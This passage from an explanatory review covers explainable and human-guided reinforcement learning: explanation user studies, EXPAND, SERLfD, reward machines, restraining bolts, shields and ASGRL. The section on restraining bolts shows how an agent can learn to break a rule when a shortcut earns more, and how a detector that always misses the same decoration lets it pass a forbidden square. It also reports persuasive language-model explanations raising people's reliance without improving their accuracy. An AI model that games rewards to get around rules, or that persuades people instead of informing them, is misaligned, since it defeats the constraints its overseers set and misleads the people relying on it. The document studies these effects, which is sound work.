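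Nineteen of 20 participants preferred the explanation with the precondition. According to the main text, 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation of cost. The published p-values are 0.00000001 and 0.03, but a two-sided binomial test on the same counts gives about 0.00004 and 0.012. Both results would still be statistically significant.

The appendix, however, gives the second count as 14 of 20, for which the same test gives about 0.115, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. It also reports that the cost explanations averaged 3.214 out of 5 for completeness. Fourteen whole-number ratings totaling 45 would give that average, and no set of 16 could, which suggests that 14 is the correct count. This evidence is weak, because the corresponding average for preconditions, 3.476, doesn't fit 19 or 20 ratings either. The preference for cost explanations is therefore uncertain,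 though the preference for preconditions is clear in any case.

These choices measure plausibility, because participants could not check whether an explanation was true. They also compared it with an alternative that gave no reason. Even so, the preferred explanations received only middling scores for completeness, and the few participants who commented mostly wanted more information, such as which actions would have worked.

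In the third study, participants played Sokoban themselves. They didn't know they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Whenever they tried an impossible action, the game showed an explanation and restarted. One group read which precondition was missing. The other saw a saliency map and learned that it marked what an AI agent would focus on in that state. The marked area included the switch.

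| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The difference in time is large, but the two groups received different information. The saliency map marked the switch but couldn't show that it needed to be on, while the other group read this in words. The study therefore shows that people learn a rule faster by reading it than by getting a hint. A group that received the same hint as text, such as "look at the switch", would have helped separate the benefit of symbols from the benefit of extra information. The study also had no group without explanations, so the saliency maps may have helped a little, done nothing or distracted people.

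Sreedharan and colleagues collected 60 responses and dropped 12 whose participants did not report looking at the explanation. They don't say how many of the 12 came from each group. If more people ignored the confusing maps than the clear sentences, dropping those people would have changed the two groups in different ways. All the participants were students. The main text describes them as graduate students, but the appendix lists nine undergraduates among the 20 people in the cost study.

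The reported spread of the times is also puzzling. The appendix describes the saliency group's figure of ±61.72 seconds as a 95 per cent confidence margin, which for 25 people implies a standard deviation of about 150 seconds. The game had a three-minute limit, and times between 0 and 180 seconds with an average of 134 can't vary that much. Either some people went well past the limit or the figure measures something else. If the margins are right, the p-values should be about 0.006 for time and 0.02 for steps, rather than the published 0.021 and 0.038. The concept group's advantage would be significant with either set of p-values.

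This study measured how well people learned the game, and the explanations described the game accurately. It didn't test whether people came to understand an agent's decisions or could tell when an explanation was false.

### Asking to see what an agent does

Finding a fault in an agent requires looking at its behaviour in many situations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. ASQ-IT, built by Amitai and colleagues, helps explain the whole policy by letting people search recordings of the agent. In a motorway game, for example, the user picks conditions from menus, such as the lanes where the car should start and finish, and gets matching video clips. The menus for this game allow 30,000 queries.

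ASQ-IT translates each query into a formula of temporal logic, which describes the order of events. For example, a query for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 and stays behind another car until it reaches lane 4 becomes

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step", and U means "until". The program reads forward through the recordings until it finds a point where a matching clip could end, then reads backward to find where the clip starts. The symbols here belong to the question. The answer is a recording, so it is always true of the agent's behaviour, but the user has to work out what it means.

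In one test, 40 lay people matched queries with clips and descriptions, choosing from four possible answers to each question. The researchers excluded two people for finishing suspiciously fast. The rest did better than chance on all six questions, and on four of them about 90 per cent of answers were correct. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding conditions that applied to the whole clip.

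Amitai and colleagues then asked 13 graduate students to find the planted trigger for the crashes. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier system that selects important moments and plays them in a fixed order. All 13 first watched the same two clips and suggested possible triggers, then used their system to test these ideas. Their answers could score from 0 (unrelated to the trigger) to 3 (the exact trigger).

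| System | People | Average score before testing their ideas | Average final score | Exactly right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The ASQ-IT group improved, while the HIGHLIGHTS group got worse. Two of the eight ASQ-IT users had included the right trigger among their first ideas, compared with four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users, but three of those four later gave it up for a vaguer answer. They complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas. ASQ-IT users could ask for such clips, and some used them to rule out wrong guesses. One first suspected that the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, but eventually identified the exact trigger.

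This is weak evidence for a difference in accuracy. If the two systems were equally good, a gap as large as four out of eight against one out of five would still appear more than half the time. The scoring also made scores in the HIGHLIGHTS group more likely to fall. People earned 2 points if they listed the right trigger among several at first, but the final answer had to be a single trigger, so anyone who started with 2 had to either name the right one or lose points. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users started with 2, compared with one ASQ-IT user. One of the researchers also sat with each participant throughout the session.

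The ASQ-IT study is more useful as a record of how people test explanations. Choosing their own clips helped participants look for evidence against their ideas, but didn't ensure that they did. One user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Many people encounter explanations as part of advice, as when a program recommends a diagnosis or a credit decision, gives its reasons, and leaves the final choice to a person. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on such tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the advice alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of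 bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed the weight of each feature, similar examples, or what would have changed the answer.

A short calculation shows why explanations can change people's behaviour without improving their judgement. Suppose the AI is right in a share p of cases. People follow its correct advice in a share f of those cases, and they reach the right answer despite wrong advice in a share g of the others. Their accuracy is then

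p · f + (1 − p) · g

If p is 0.8, f is 0.7 and g is 0.5, people's accuracy is 66 per cent. If an explanation makes them five percentage points more likely to follow any advice, good or bad, f rises to 0.75, g falls to 0.45, and accuracy rises to 69 per cent. Accuracy rises only because the AI is usually right, since people are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI were usually wrong, the same change would lower their accuracy. A good study therefore has to report f and g separately.

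In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI's predictions but didn't meaningfully improve the accuracy of their decisions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. The more persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable.

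Explanations may make people more confident even when their answers don't improve. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time in the past, so most of them could have expected to do better by accepting its answers, but the explanations didn't lead them to do so.

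*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, with no measurable fall in how often they overruled wrong advice. In the formula, f rose and g stayed about the same. The paper still warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish good advice from bad, since people got no better at catching the AI's mistakes.

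Measures of trust can't settle whether an explanation is true or whether it helps. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 experiments with human participants, lists trust and reliance among the main outcomes that researchers study. Both can rise when an explanation is merely plausible.

These results come mostly from tasks where people choose between a few given answers, and Haag's analysis covers only such tasks. The Sokoban players, by contrast, were missing a rule that the explanation supplied. An explanation probably helps most when it contains something the person needs and can't get from the recommendation itself. A doctor who already has the AI's diagnosis may gain little from a list of the features behind it, unless she can check one of them and find it wrong.

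## How can advice about what matters be built into a network's training?

A doctor wanted Kim and colleagues' eye-disease network to give one type of aneurysm less weight in mild cases. Advice like this about what matters in a decision gives a developer more information than a list of wrong grades would, because it identifies one of the many possible causes of a wrong grade.

Developers can build advice into a learner at several points. The table takes "avoid the skull" in Montezuma's Revenge as the example.

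| Where the advice enters | What the developer does | How the advice can lose its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Sets the network's numbers so that jumping already scores well near the skull | Later training can overwrite the numbers |
| Inputs | Adds the fact "skull on the left" to the screen image | The network can learn to give the new input little weight |
| Loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible | Adds a penalty when walking into the skull scores higher than jumping | The other parts of the loss can outweigh the penalty |
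| Reward | Takes away points when the figure goes near the skull | A route past the skull can earn more than it costs |
| Allowed actions | Removes "left" from the choices when the skull is on the left | The skull detector can miss the skull |

Najar and Chetouani divide the process differently, into the reward function, the estimated values of actions, the policy and the final decision. They classify rules built into a value-estimating network as advice about values, whether the rules are added before or during training.

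### Rules compiled into a network

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Wisconsin wrote rules directly into networks. Their system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), starts from a set of rules that are roughly right. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* describes how KBANN builds a network whose connections match the way the rules depend on one another. If one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition, the first rule's unit feeds into the second's.

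A unit can represent a rule. Suppose it adds 4 for each condition that holds and becomes active when the total passes 6. With the conditions "skull close" and "on the floor", the total is 8 if both hold and 4 if only one does, so the unit computes "and". Lowering the threshold to 2 turns it into "or". Ordinary training on examples then adjusts all these numbers, which can repair a faulty rule but can also leave a unit that no longer matches any rule a person would write.

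Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. *Incorporating Advice into Agents that Learn from Reinforcements* presents a forerunner of that system, in which an observer watches the agent and occasionally makes a suggestion in a simple programming language. The system inserts the suggestion into the network that estimates the value of actions, and further training refines it. Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice raised the expected reward at whatever stage of training the agent received it, and that later advice could raise it again. Compiled rules can therefore improve a partly trained network as well as give a new one a better starting point.

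The method needs inputs that the rules can refer to. A network that receives only the screen image has no input for "skull close", so a programmer would first have to supply a grounding for it. The adviser also has to write simple code.

### Right answers for the right reasons

A picture offers an easier way to say what matters, because a person can mark the relevant part. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, cite three studies that used such marks to train image classifiers. Those studies pushed the network's saliency map towards the map a person had drawn, so that the network would be right for the right reasons, and the classifiers did better on new images. A typical loss has the form

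L = L_answers + λ · average of (Aᵢ − eᵢ)²

where L_answers measures the wrong answers, Aᵢ is 1 if the person marked pixel i and 0 if not, and eᵢ is the importance of that pixel in the network's own map, from 0 to 1. Suppose a driving program brakes at a stop sign. If its map gives 0.2 to a pixel on the sign and 0.9 to a pixel on a tree, the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.81, and training reduces both.

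The penalty applies to the map, so it changes what the network relies on only to the extent that the map shows this accurately. A network could in principle learn to produce an approved map while still relying on the tree.

### Blurring what doesn't matter

Guan and colleagues built EXPAND, which changes the image instead. It trains agents to play games from screen images. After every fourth game, it shows a human trainer a recording of the latest one. She presses one key if an action was good and another if it was bad, and indicates which objects mattered. Software detects and tracks objects and draws boxes around them, so in the driving game Enduro she only has to deselect the irrelevant lanes and cars. She can also draw boxes by hand. EXPAND applies each judgement to the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, assuming that the same objects mattered throughout.

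EXPAND then makes copies of each image in which everything outside the boxes is blurry. If M is 1 for pixels inside a box and 0 elsewhere, x is the original image and G(x) is the same image after blurring, then

copy = M · x + (1 − M) · G(x)

The published formula swaps M and 1 − M, which would blur the objects the trainer marked. This must be a misprint, because the accompanying text and example both describe blurring the rest of the image.

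Researchers often vary training images to make a network more robust, but they usually make only mild changes, such as shifting the picture by a few pixels, because a bigger change might destroy something important. The trainer's boxes mark where bigger changes are safe. Guan and colleagues chose blurring over blacking out because a black patch can mean something. In Pixel-Taxi, one of their test games, the black cell is the destination.

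EXPAND makes five copies of each image, with different strengths of blur, and trains the network to satisfy two demands. The first is that the network should agree with the trainer about the action, on the original and on the copies. The advantage of an action a in state s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (highest Q in s)

which is 0 for the action the network rates best and negative for the others. The advantage loss, L_A, depends on the trainer's mark:

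- If she marked the action as good, L_A = (highest Q in s) − Q(s, a).
- If she marked it as bad and it has the highest Q, L_A = Q(s, a) − (Q of the next best action − 0.05).
- If she marked it as bad and another action has a higher Q, L_A = 0.

The second demand is that blurring should make no difference to the network's estimates. The invariance loss is

L_I = average of |Q(s, a) − Q(f(s), a)|

taken over all actions and all five copies f(s). The total that EXPAND adds to the ordinary loss from the game's reward is L_A + 0.1 · L_I.

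Suppose the skull is close on the left, and the agent walks into it. The trainer marks "left" as bad and indicates the figure and the skull. To keep the arithmetic short, take two actions and one blurred copy:

| Image | Q for jumping | Q for left | Advantage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 − (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.15 |
| Background blurred | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 − (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.35 |

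Each estimate moves by 0.10 when only the background changes, so the network must be using the background. The invariance loss is 0.10 and adds 0.01 to the total loss. Training on these losses lowers the value of "left", raises the value of jumping, and brings the estimates for the two images closer together.

Guan and colleagues want the loss for bad actions to put a bad action at least 0.05 below the best alternative, but as printed, the loss becomes zero as soon as any other action overtakes the bad one. With jumping at 0.60, for example, this loss no longer lowers "left" once it has fallen to 0.59.

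Kambhampati and colleagues call such advice "quasi-symbolic" because the trainer works with objects, such as a car or a skull, while the network works with pixels and forms its own representations. The trainer can convey that the skull mattered and that walking left was bad, but not that skulls are deadly without a sword. Blurring also leaves large objects visible as smudges, so a network can pass the invariance test and still use the background to some extent.

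### Five games with a simulated trainer

In most of their tests, Guan and colleagues used a previously trained network instead of people to judge the actions, and hand-written programs to mark the objects. This gave every method the same consistent feedback and made it practical to run each one five times. They compared EXPAND with DQN-Feedback, the same learner with good-or-bad judgements but no boxes marking the objects, and with DQN-TAMER, an existing method that learns to predict the trainer's judgements.

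| Task | What the program marked | Result for EXPAND |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi: deliver the right passenger | taxi, passenger, destination | near-best play with 35 per cent fewer samples |
| Pong | ball and both paddles | near-best play with 35 per cent fewer samples |
| Enduro: overtake cars within 1,000 steps | player's car, lanes, cars ahead | a steady score over 60 after 80,000 samples, compared with 120,000 for DQN-TAMER |
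| Asterix | player, nearby targets and enemies | clearly better than both other methods |
| Montezuma's Revenge: leave the first room | figure and nearby objects, such as the skull, key and ladders | about the same as DQN-Feedback |

EXPAND collects feedback at fixed intervals, so an agent that needs less play to learn also needs fewer judgements from its trainer. The researchers inferred from this that EXPAND saves the trainer effort.

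According to a caption in the paper, EXPAND performs best in all five tasks, but the main text reports no gain over plain feedback in Montezuma's Revenge and doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the first room always looks the same except for the player's figure and a few other things. The program marked most of what the player has to deal with, so there may have been little left for the network to learn to ignore. In Pixel-Taxi, by contrast, the passengers' positions change in every game, and a network can easily learn to respond to a location instead of a passenger.

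Another comparison supports the claim that the gain came from the boxes, which determined what to blur. When Guan and colleagues instead blurred whole images or cropped them at random, the extra copies didn't help, and in some tasks they made performance worse. However, the team varied only the images that the trainer had judged, and other researchers have had good results from applying such changes to all of an agent's experience.

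Two other ways of using the boxes did badly. Ex-AGIL trains a second network to predict which pixels a person would mark and hides the rest from the agent. It beat plain feedback only in Pong. Attention-Align uses a penalty like the one for image classifiers to push the agent's saliency map towards the trainer's boxes. It failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues suspect that training the map interfered with learning to collect reward, since reinforcement learning is less stable than learning from labelled pictures. This is a reason for caution with such penalties in games, but it doesn't rule them out. The researchers tried one kind of saliency map and took the strength of the penalty, 0.1, from earlier work on classification, so a version tuned for games might have done better.

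EXPAND uses the blurred copies twice, once in each loss. Either use alone improved considerably on plain feedback, and the two together did best.

### Thirty minutes with human trainers

People give fewer judgements than a program and make more mistakes. Guan and colleagues therefore also had three graduate students train agents, but only in Enduro. The system prompted them for feedback every ten games, for about five minutes at a time and at most 30 minutes in all. Each method was run three times.

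With plain feedback, the trainers gave 2,405 judgements on average. With EXPAND, they gave 2,026 judgements with objects marked, 16 per cent fewer, yet the agents scored significantly higher. Both counts of judgements amount to more than one a second, which suggests that they include the frames to which the system copied each keypress.

This comparison holds the trainer's time fixed, which is what a user would care about, and it shows that marking objects need not take long. But the conditions were favorable, because the detector could already find the lanes and cars, and anyone can see what matters on a road. Three runs are too few to show how much the benefit varies between trainers, and the students may have been more familiar with such systems than most users. In a game without a ready-made detector, the trainer would have to draw many more boxes, and the gap between 2,026 and 2,405 would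 probably widen.

### What did the demonstrator mean?

People often show a robot what to do instead of telling it, and the robot then has to work out which features of the demonstration mattered. *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Zha, Guan and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes a ring and a block into two square regions, L1 and L2. One region is blue and the other yellow, and the colours can swap between attempts. A person pushes the ring into L1, which happens to be blue, and the block into L2. She means to show that the ring belongs in the blue region, but the same movements would also show that it belongs in L1.

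Their system, SERLfD, uses a shared vocabulary to resolve this. Robotics experts supply a list of concepts with a classifier for each, such as "block at yellow" and "block at L2". A network then assigns each concept a weight uᵢ for how much it matters in the current state. With pᵢ equal to 1 if the concept is true and −1 if it is false, the system computes

h = Σ uᵢ · pᵢ

and adds the change in h at each step to the agent's reward. Suppose "block at yellow" has a weight of 0.8 and "block at L2" has 0.1, and the weights stay the same during the push. Before the push, both concepts are false and h is −0.9. If the arm pushes the block into L1 while L1 is yellow, h rises to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, for a bonus of 1.6. If it pushes the block into L2 while L2 is blue, h rises only to −0.7, for a bonus of 0.2.

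The system learns the weights itself. It stores successful attempts, including the demonstrations, separately from failures, and adjusts the weights so that the resulting rewards separate the two groups. When the colours swap, an attempt that puts the block in L2 fails, and the weight on "block at L2" should decrease. Zha and colleagues call the weights self-explanations because the agent uses them to interpret what it has seen.

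They tested SERLfD on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with 8 to 16 demonstrations per task, and on a version of Pacman, with five demonstrations. SERLfD agents generally learned more steadily and scored higher than agents that had the same demonstrations but no weights. For one of the two learning algorithms, the gain was smaller in the easiest task, where the colours never swapped. Each curve for the robot tasks averages only three runs.

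The weights can reach the agent through its reward, its inputs or both. The agents that received the weights as extra inputs did best, even without the reward bonus. Zha and colleagues think this is because a list of weights contains more detail than a single number. The weights came from the same kind of network in every version and only their route to the agent differed, so the result can help people choose where advice should enter.

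Zha and colleagues inspected the weights and found that colours generally counted for more than locations, as the demonstrator intended. After the block was in place, however, one agent gave more weight to "ring at L1" than to "ring at blue". Only one region was free by then, so the two concepts referred to the same place and neither could distinguish success from failure. The weights therefore reflect what has separated good attempts from bad ones, which may not match what the person had in mind.

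SERLfD also needs an existing reward that is given only for the correct result. The symbols help the agent find the right interpretation of the demonstrations sooner, but the reward determines which interpretation is right. With only demonstrations and no task reward, there would be no signal that an attempt had failed. The tests also assumed near-perfect object tracking, which a real robot would not have.

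A missing concept is harder to notice when a system is interpreting a demonstration than when it is searching for an explanation. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that the system may settle on a wrong interpretation that uses concepts it has, when the right one needs a concept it lacks. If the experts had left out the colours, for example, SERLfD could only have looked for a pattern in locations. The researchers suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about its interpretation.

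### Asking the person

Later work lets people fill such gaps in ordinary language. In *InterPreT* (2024), a person explains why a robot's action can't work, for instance that it can't wash a plate because the plate is too far away. A language model turns the explanation into concepts. It is instructed to reuse existing concepts where possible and to leave out any precondition the person didn't mention. The vocabulary can grow from the user's remarks, whereas SERLfD relied on experts to prepare the whole list in advance.

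A robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) builds on the observation that people keep the features they are paying attention to steady across demonstrations. If a person always carries a cup upright but at many different heights, the robot treats the height as unclear, says so in words, and asks for demonstrations that address it. These requests recovered the intended reward significantly better than random requests.

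In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask*, people gave three demonstrations per task. Before that, the robot either asked without comment, showed how it would currently behave, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers made sure it always named the right feature. The study can therefore show whether people give better demonstrations after a correct explanation, but not what happens when the robot asks about the wrong thing. That could easily happen, because a feature may also vary widely when the person doesn't care about it.

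## How can rules, goals and rough plans guide a learner?

A trainer who marks the skull on a screen gives advice about one moment. People also give advice about whole courses of action: they list steps in order, forbid something along the way, sketch a plan from memory, or ask the learner to move more gently. A program has to detect the concepts in this advice, and its mistakes can do lasting damage because what the learner should do next depends on what has already happened.

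### Tasks as small state machines

Programmers usually write an agent's reward function but give the agent only the numbers it produces. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, argue that the agent could learn faster if it also had access to the function's structure. Their reward machine, first proposed in 2018, is a small state machine over concepts that tracks the task's current stage and sets the reward for that stage.

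A simple reward machine has a finite set of states, a starting state and, for tasks that end, one or more final states. Two functions define how it works:

next state = δᵤ(u, σ)

reward = δᵣ(u, σ)

where u is the current state and σ is the set of concepts that are true at that moment. A separate labelling function, such as a set of trained classifiers, works out σ from what happens in the environment.

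The standard example is a simulated office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one square at a time, picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee square, and breaks any decoration it steps on. For the task "fetch coffee, then deliver it, without stepping on the decorations", the machine needs only these transitions:

| Current state | What is true | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | coffee, no decoration | Has coffee | 0 |
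| Has coffee | office, no decoration | Finished | 1 |
| Either | decoration | Finished | 0 |
| Either | anything else | No change | 0 |

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe a successful run of four moves in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. Squares are numbered by column and row.

| Move | Square reached | What is true there | Machine's state | Reward |
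|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | nothing | No coffee | none |
| Left | (3, 6) | coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Right | (4, 6) | nothing | Has coffee | 0 |
| Down | (4, 5) | nothing | Has coffee | 0 |
| Down | (4, 4) | office | Finished | 1 |

The agent stands on (4, 6) twice. It should go left the first time and down the second, but a policy that receives only the position cannot distinguish the two visits. An agent that always goes left there shuttles between that square and the coffee, and one that always goes down reaches the office with nothing to deliver. The learner therefore needs the machine's state as an extra input. The reward depends only on the current position, the machine's state and the next move, so standard learning algorithms then work without any other memory of the past.

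A machine of this kind can express loops, conditions and steps the agent may do in any order, but it can't count without limit. "Bring three coffees" needs one state per coffee, while "bring as many coffees as there were letters" would need infinitely many states if the number of letters has no upper bound.

### Learning faster from the machine

The structure lets an agent learn more from each move. Suppose it enters the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that the office is a poor place to look for coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method also works out what the same move would have earned in every other state of the machine, and trains on all the results. The agent therefore learns how to reach the office with coffee before it has ever carried any. They prove that the method converges to the best policy on small tasks where the learner can store a separate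 value for every situation, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

Another of their methods trains a separate skill for each transition, such as one for getting coffee, and a controller that chooses among the skills. This method often learns faster at first but can end up with a worse result. The coffee skill is rewarded for reaching any coffee, so it learns to go to the nearest one, even if a different one would make the whole trip shorter.

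Both effects appeared in tests on the simulated half-cheetah robot. In one task, the robot earned 1,000 points for every lap between two markers. By the end of training, it completed about nine laps per episode with reused experience but about six with separate skills, because it ran at full speed to each marker and overshot. A learner that saw the machine's state but used neither method was no better than random after 30 million steps. In another task, the robot only had to run to a distant point. Separate skills worked best here, getting it there in under 90 steps. Reused experience was unreliable because the robot rarely got any reward in any state of the machine.

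### When the machine is in the wrong state

In all these tests, the labelling function was always right. Real sensors and classifiers make mistakes, and even a good one can mislead when a concept is rare. Only two of the office's 108 squares have coffee. If a coffee sensor fires on 99 per cent of visits to those two squares and on 1 per cent of visits to the others, then in 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, it would fire 198 times on coffee squares and 106 times on other squares. Parac and colleagues calculate that coffee is therefore present only about 65 per cent of the time when the sensor fires.

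Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, show that one false alarm can put a reward machine in the wrong state. In their example, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. One pyrite square looks 60 per cent likely to contain gold. If the program counts anything above 50 per cent as gold, the reward machine moves to "has gold" when the robot digs there, and the robot sets off for the depot with worthless rock. The error persists because the program computes each state from the one before.

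A more careful program keeps a probability for every state of the machine. Write b(u) for the current probability of state u, and P(σ) for the probability that exactly the concepts in σ are true. Then

new b(u′) = Σ P(σ) · b(u)

where the sum covers every combination of u and σ that leads to u′. After the coffee sensor fires once, the probabilities are about 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for "no coffee". The policy receives both numbers, so it could learn, for example, to visit another coffee square on the way when the detour is short.

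Li and colleagues found a flaw in this update too. It treats repeated readings as separate pieces of evidence, but a classifier that misjudges a square once will probably misjudge it again. Suppose the robot gives a square a 30 per cent chance of containing gold and digs there five times. The update raises that probability to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Digging again doesn't change whether the square contains gold, so the probability should stay at 30 per cent. The researchers warn that such errors can lead to dangerous behaviour. One of their alternatives is a model that estimates the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that digging again in the same place adds nothing.

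Parac and colleagues deal with noisy sensors when a program has to learn the machine itself. If the sensors were perfect, a single successful episode that the current machine doesn't count as a success would prove the machine wrong, but with noisy sensors, the sensor may be at fault instead. Their program, Prob-IRM, samples several plausible versions of each noisy recording and searches for a simple machine that fits the most likely ones. It learns a new machine only when the average mismatch between the current machine's probabilities and the actual outcomes passes a threshold. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than networks that relied on their own memory of the history. However, Prob-IRM updates its probabilities with the formula above, so a sensor that always misfires at the same spot would probably mislead it too.

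Both methods rely on some information that is more reliable than the sensors. Prob-IRM always receives correct information about whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Li and colleagues assume that the agent gets the true reward during training, though not afterwards. They prove that, under this assumption, the choice of detector doesn't change which policy is best, although it can affect how easily the agent finds that policy. The assumption is important because if the detector set the reward, the robot would earn points for delivering pyrite, and more training would make it better at doing so.

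### Rewarding obedience and preventing disobedience

People can also write such advice as formulas in temporal logic, which ASQ-IT uses for its queries. With G for "always", F for "eventually" and ¬ for "not", the office task becomes

G(¬decoration) ∧ F(coffee ∧ F office)

Software can translate many formulas of this kind into reward machines. Restraining bolts and shields are two common ways to make a learner respect a formula. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo et al., 2019) developed the restraining bolt, which adds reward when the agent's behaviour satisfies the formula. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that could break the formula.

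An agent with a restraining bolt may still break the rule, because at best it learns the policy with the highest total reward, whether or not that policy obeys the rule. Suppose delivering the coffee earns 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and breaking a decoration doesn't end the episode. A shortcut across a decoration takes 4 steps, and the safe route takes 14. If the bolt adds 0.2 to the delivery reward when the decorations are intact, the safe route is worth 1.2 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.27, and the shortcut is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the best policy breaks the decoration. The bolt would have to add about 2 to make the safe route better.

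Even with a large enough bonus, the agent will break decorations while it is learning. But a bolt needs no model of how the world works. It needs detectors for the concepts in the formula, and the learner must receive a record of how much of the formula the agent has already satisfied, for the same reason that the coffee agent needed the machine's state.

A shield can guarantee that the agent never breaks the rule, even during training, but only if its model covers every possible result of each action. The model can ignore rewards and exact probabilities. For example, if the model leaves out the chance of sliding on a wet floor, the shield will let the robot move towards a decoration two squares away, and the robot may slide into the decoration. If the model includes results that can't happen, the shield may block the only corridor to the coffee.

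Shields suit prohibitions better than goals. An agent breaks the rule "never step on a decoration" with a single step, which a shield can block. No single step breaks the goal "deliver the coffee eventually", because the agent could always deliver it later. A designer might therefore use a shield for the decorations and a reward for the delivery.

Wrong detections weaken both methods. If a bolt's detector misses decorations at random 10 per cent of the time, the agent loses the bonus in only nine out of ten violations, and a slightly larger bonus makes up for it. If the detector always misses the same decoration, no bonus is large enough, and the agent may learn to take the shortcut through that square. A shield that misses the same decoration will let the agent through every time, even though the proof that the shield is safe will still look valid.

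### Plans with mistakes in them

Someone who knows a task fairly well can often describe how to do it but will leave things out. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, give the example of a household robot that has to reach a room behind a locked door. The user tells it to get a key, open the door and go through. She forgets that the house has several keys and only the red one works. She doesn't know that this robot's battery runs down and must be recharged on the way. She also wrongly thinks the door stays open after the robot passes through.

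She gives this advice as a planning model, a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. A system that follows her plans literally will fail, because it will try to reach a state where the robot is in the room and the door is still open. The researchers' system, ASGRL, assumes much less about the model:

- The goal facts in the model are true only when the robot has really reached the goal.
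- At least one real route to the goal makes the model's facts true in the same order as at least one of its plans.

The system can't identify the right plan, so it looks for landmarks, which are facts that every plan in the model must make true at some point, such as "has key" and "door open". If every plan makes "has key" true before "door open", the plan that matches reality does too. Taking landmarks from the actions' preconditions helps the system avoid side effects, such as the door being open at the end.

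Landmarks alone aren't enough. "Has key" is true whichever key the robot picks up, and a learner that gets its reward for any key will pick up the nearest, like the coffee skill that headed for the nearest coffee. ASGRL therefore trains several skills for each landmark and rewards them for ending in different states. A skill z that makes the landmark true in state s earns

1 + α · log p(z | s)

where p(z | s) is the estimated probability that a robot found in state s got there by using skill z, and α sets the strength of the second term. A skill that never makes the landmark true earns 0.

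Suppose α is 0.5 and two skills end with the nearest key equally often. Then p is 0.5 and each skill earns a reward of about 0.65. If one of them switches to the red key, p becomes 1 for both, and both earn 1. The designers keep the second term above −1, so reaching the landmark in a state that other skills also reach is always better than not reaching it.

A controller then learns which skill to use for each landmark and gets a reward only when the robot reaches the final goal. One skill might open the door with the battery almost empty, while another visits the charger first. The controller learns that only the second leads to success, even though the user's model doesn't mention a battery. With three skills for each of three landmarks, it chooses among 27 combinations.

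Guan and colleagues tested ASGRL in three simulated environments, with ten training runs per method:

- In the household, they tried the model with the missing keys and a smaller one that described only going through the door and on to the destination.
- In a version of Minecraft, the robot had to build a ladder. The model implied that one piece of wood was enough, but the task needed several.
- In a game based on Montezuma's Revenge, the player had to collect two keys downstairs and return. The model left out that one key was hidden in a rock, that the ladder broke after one use, and that there was a tube leading down. The player had to go down the tube and save the ladder for the way back.

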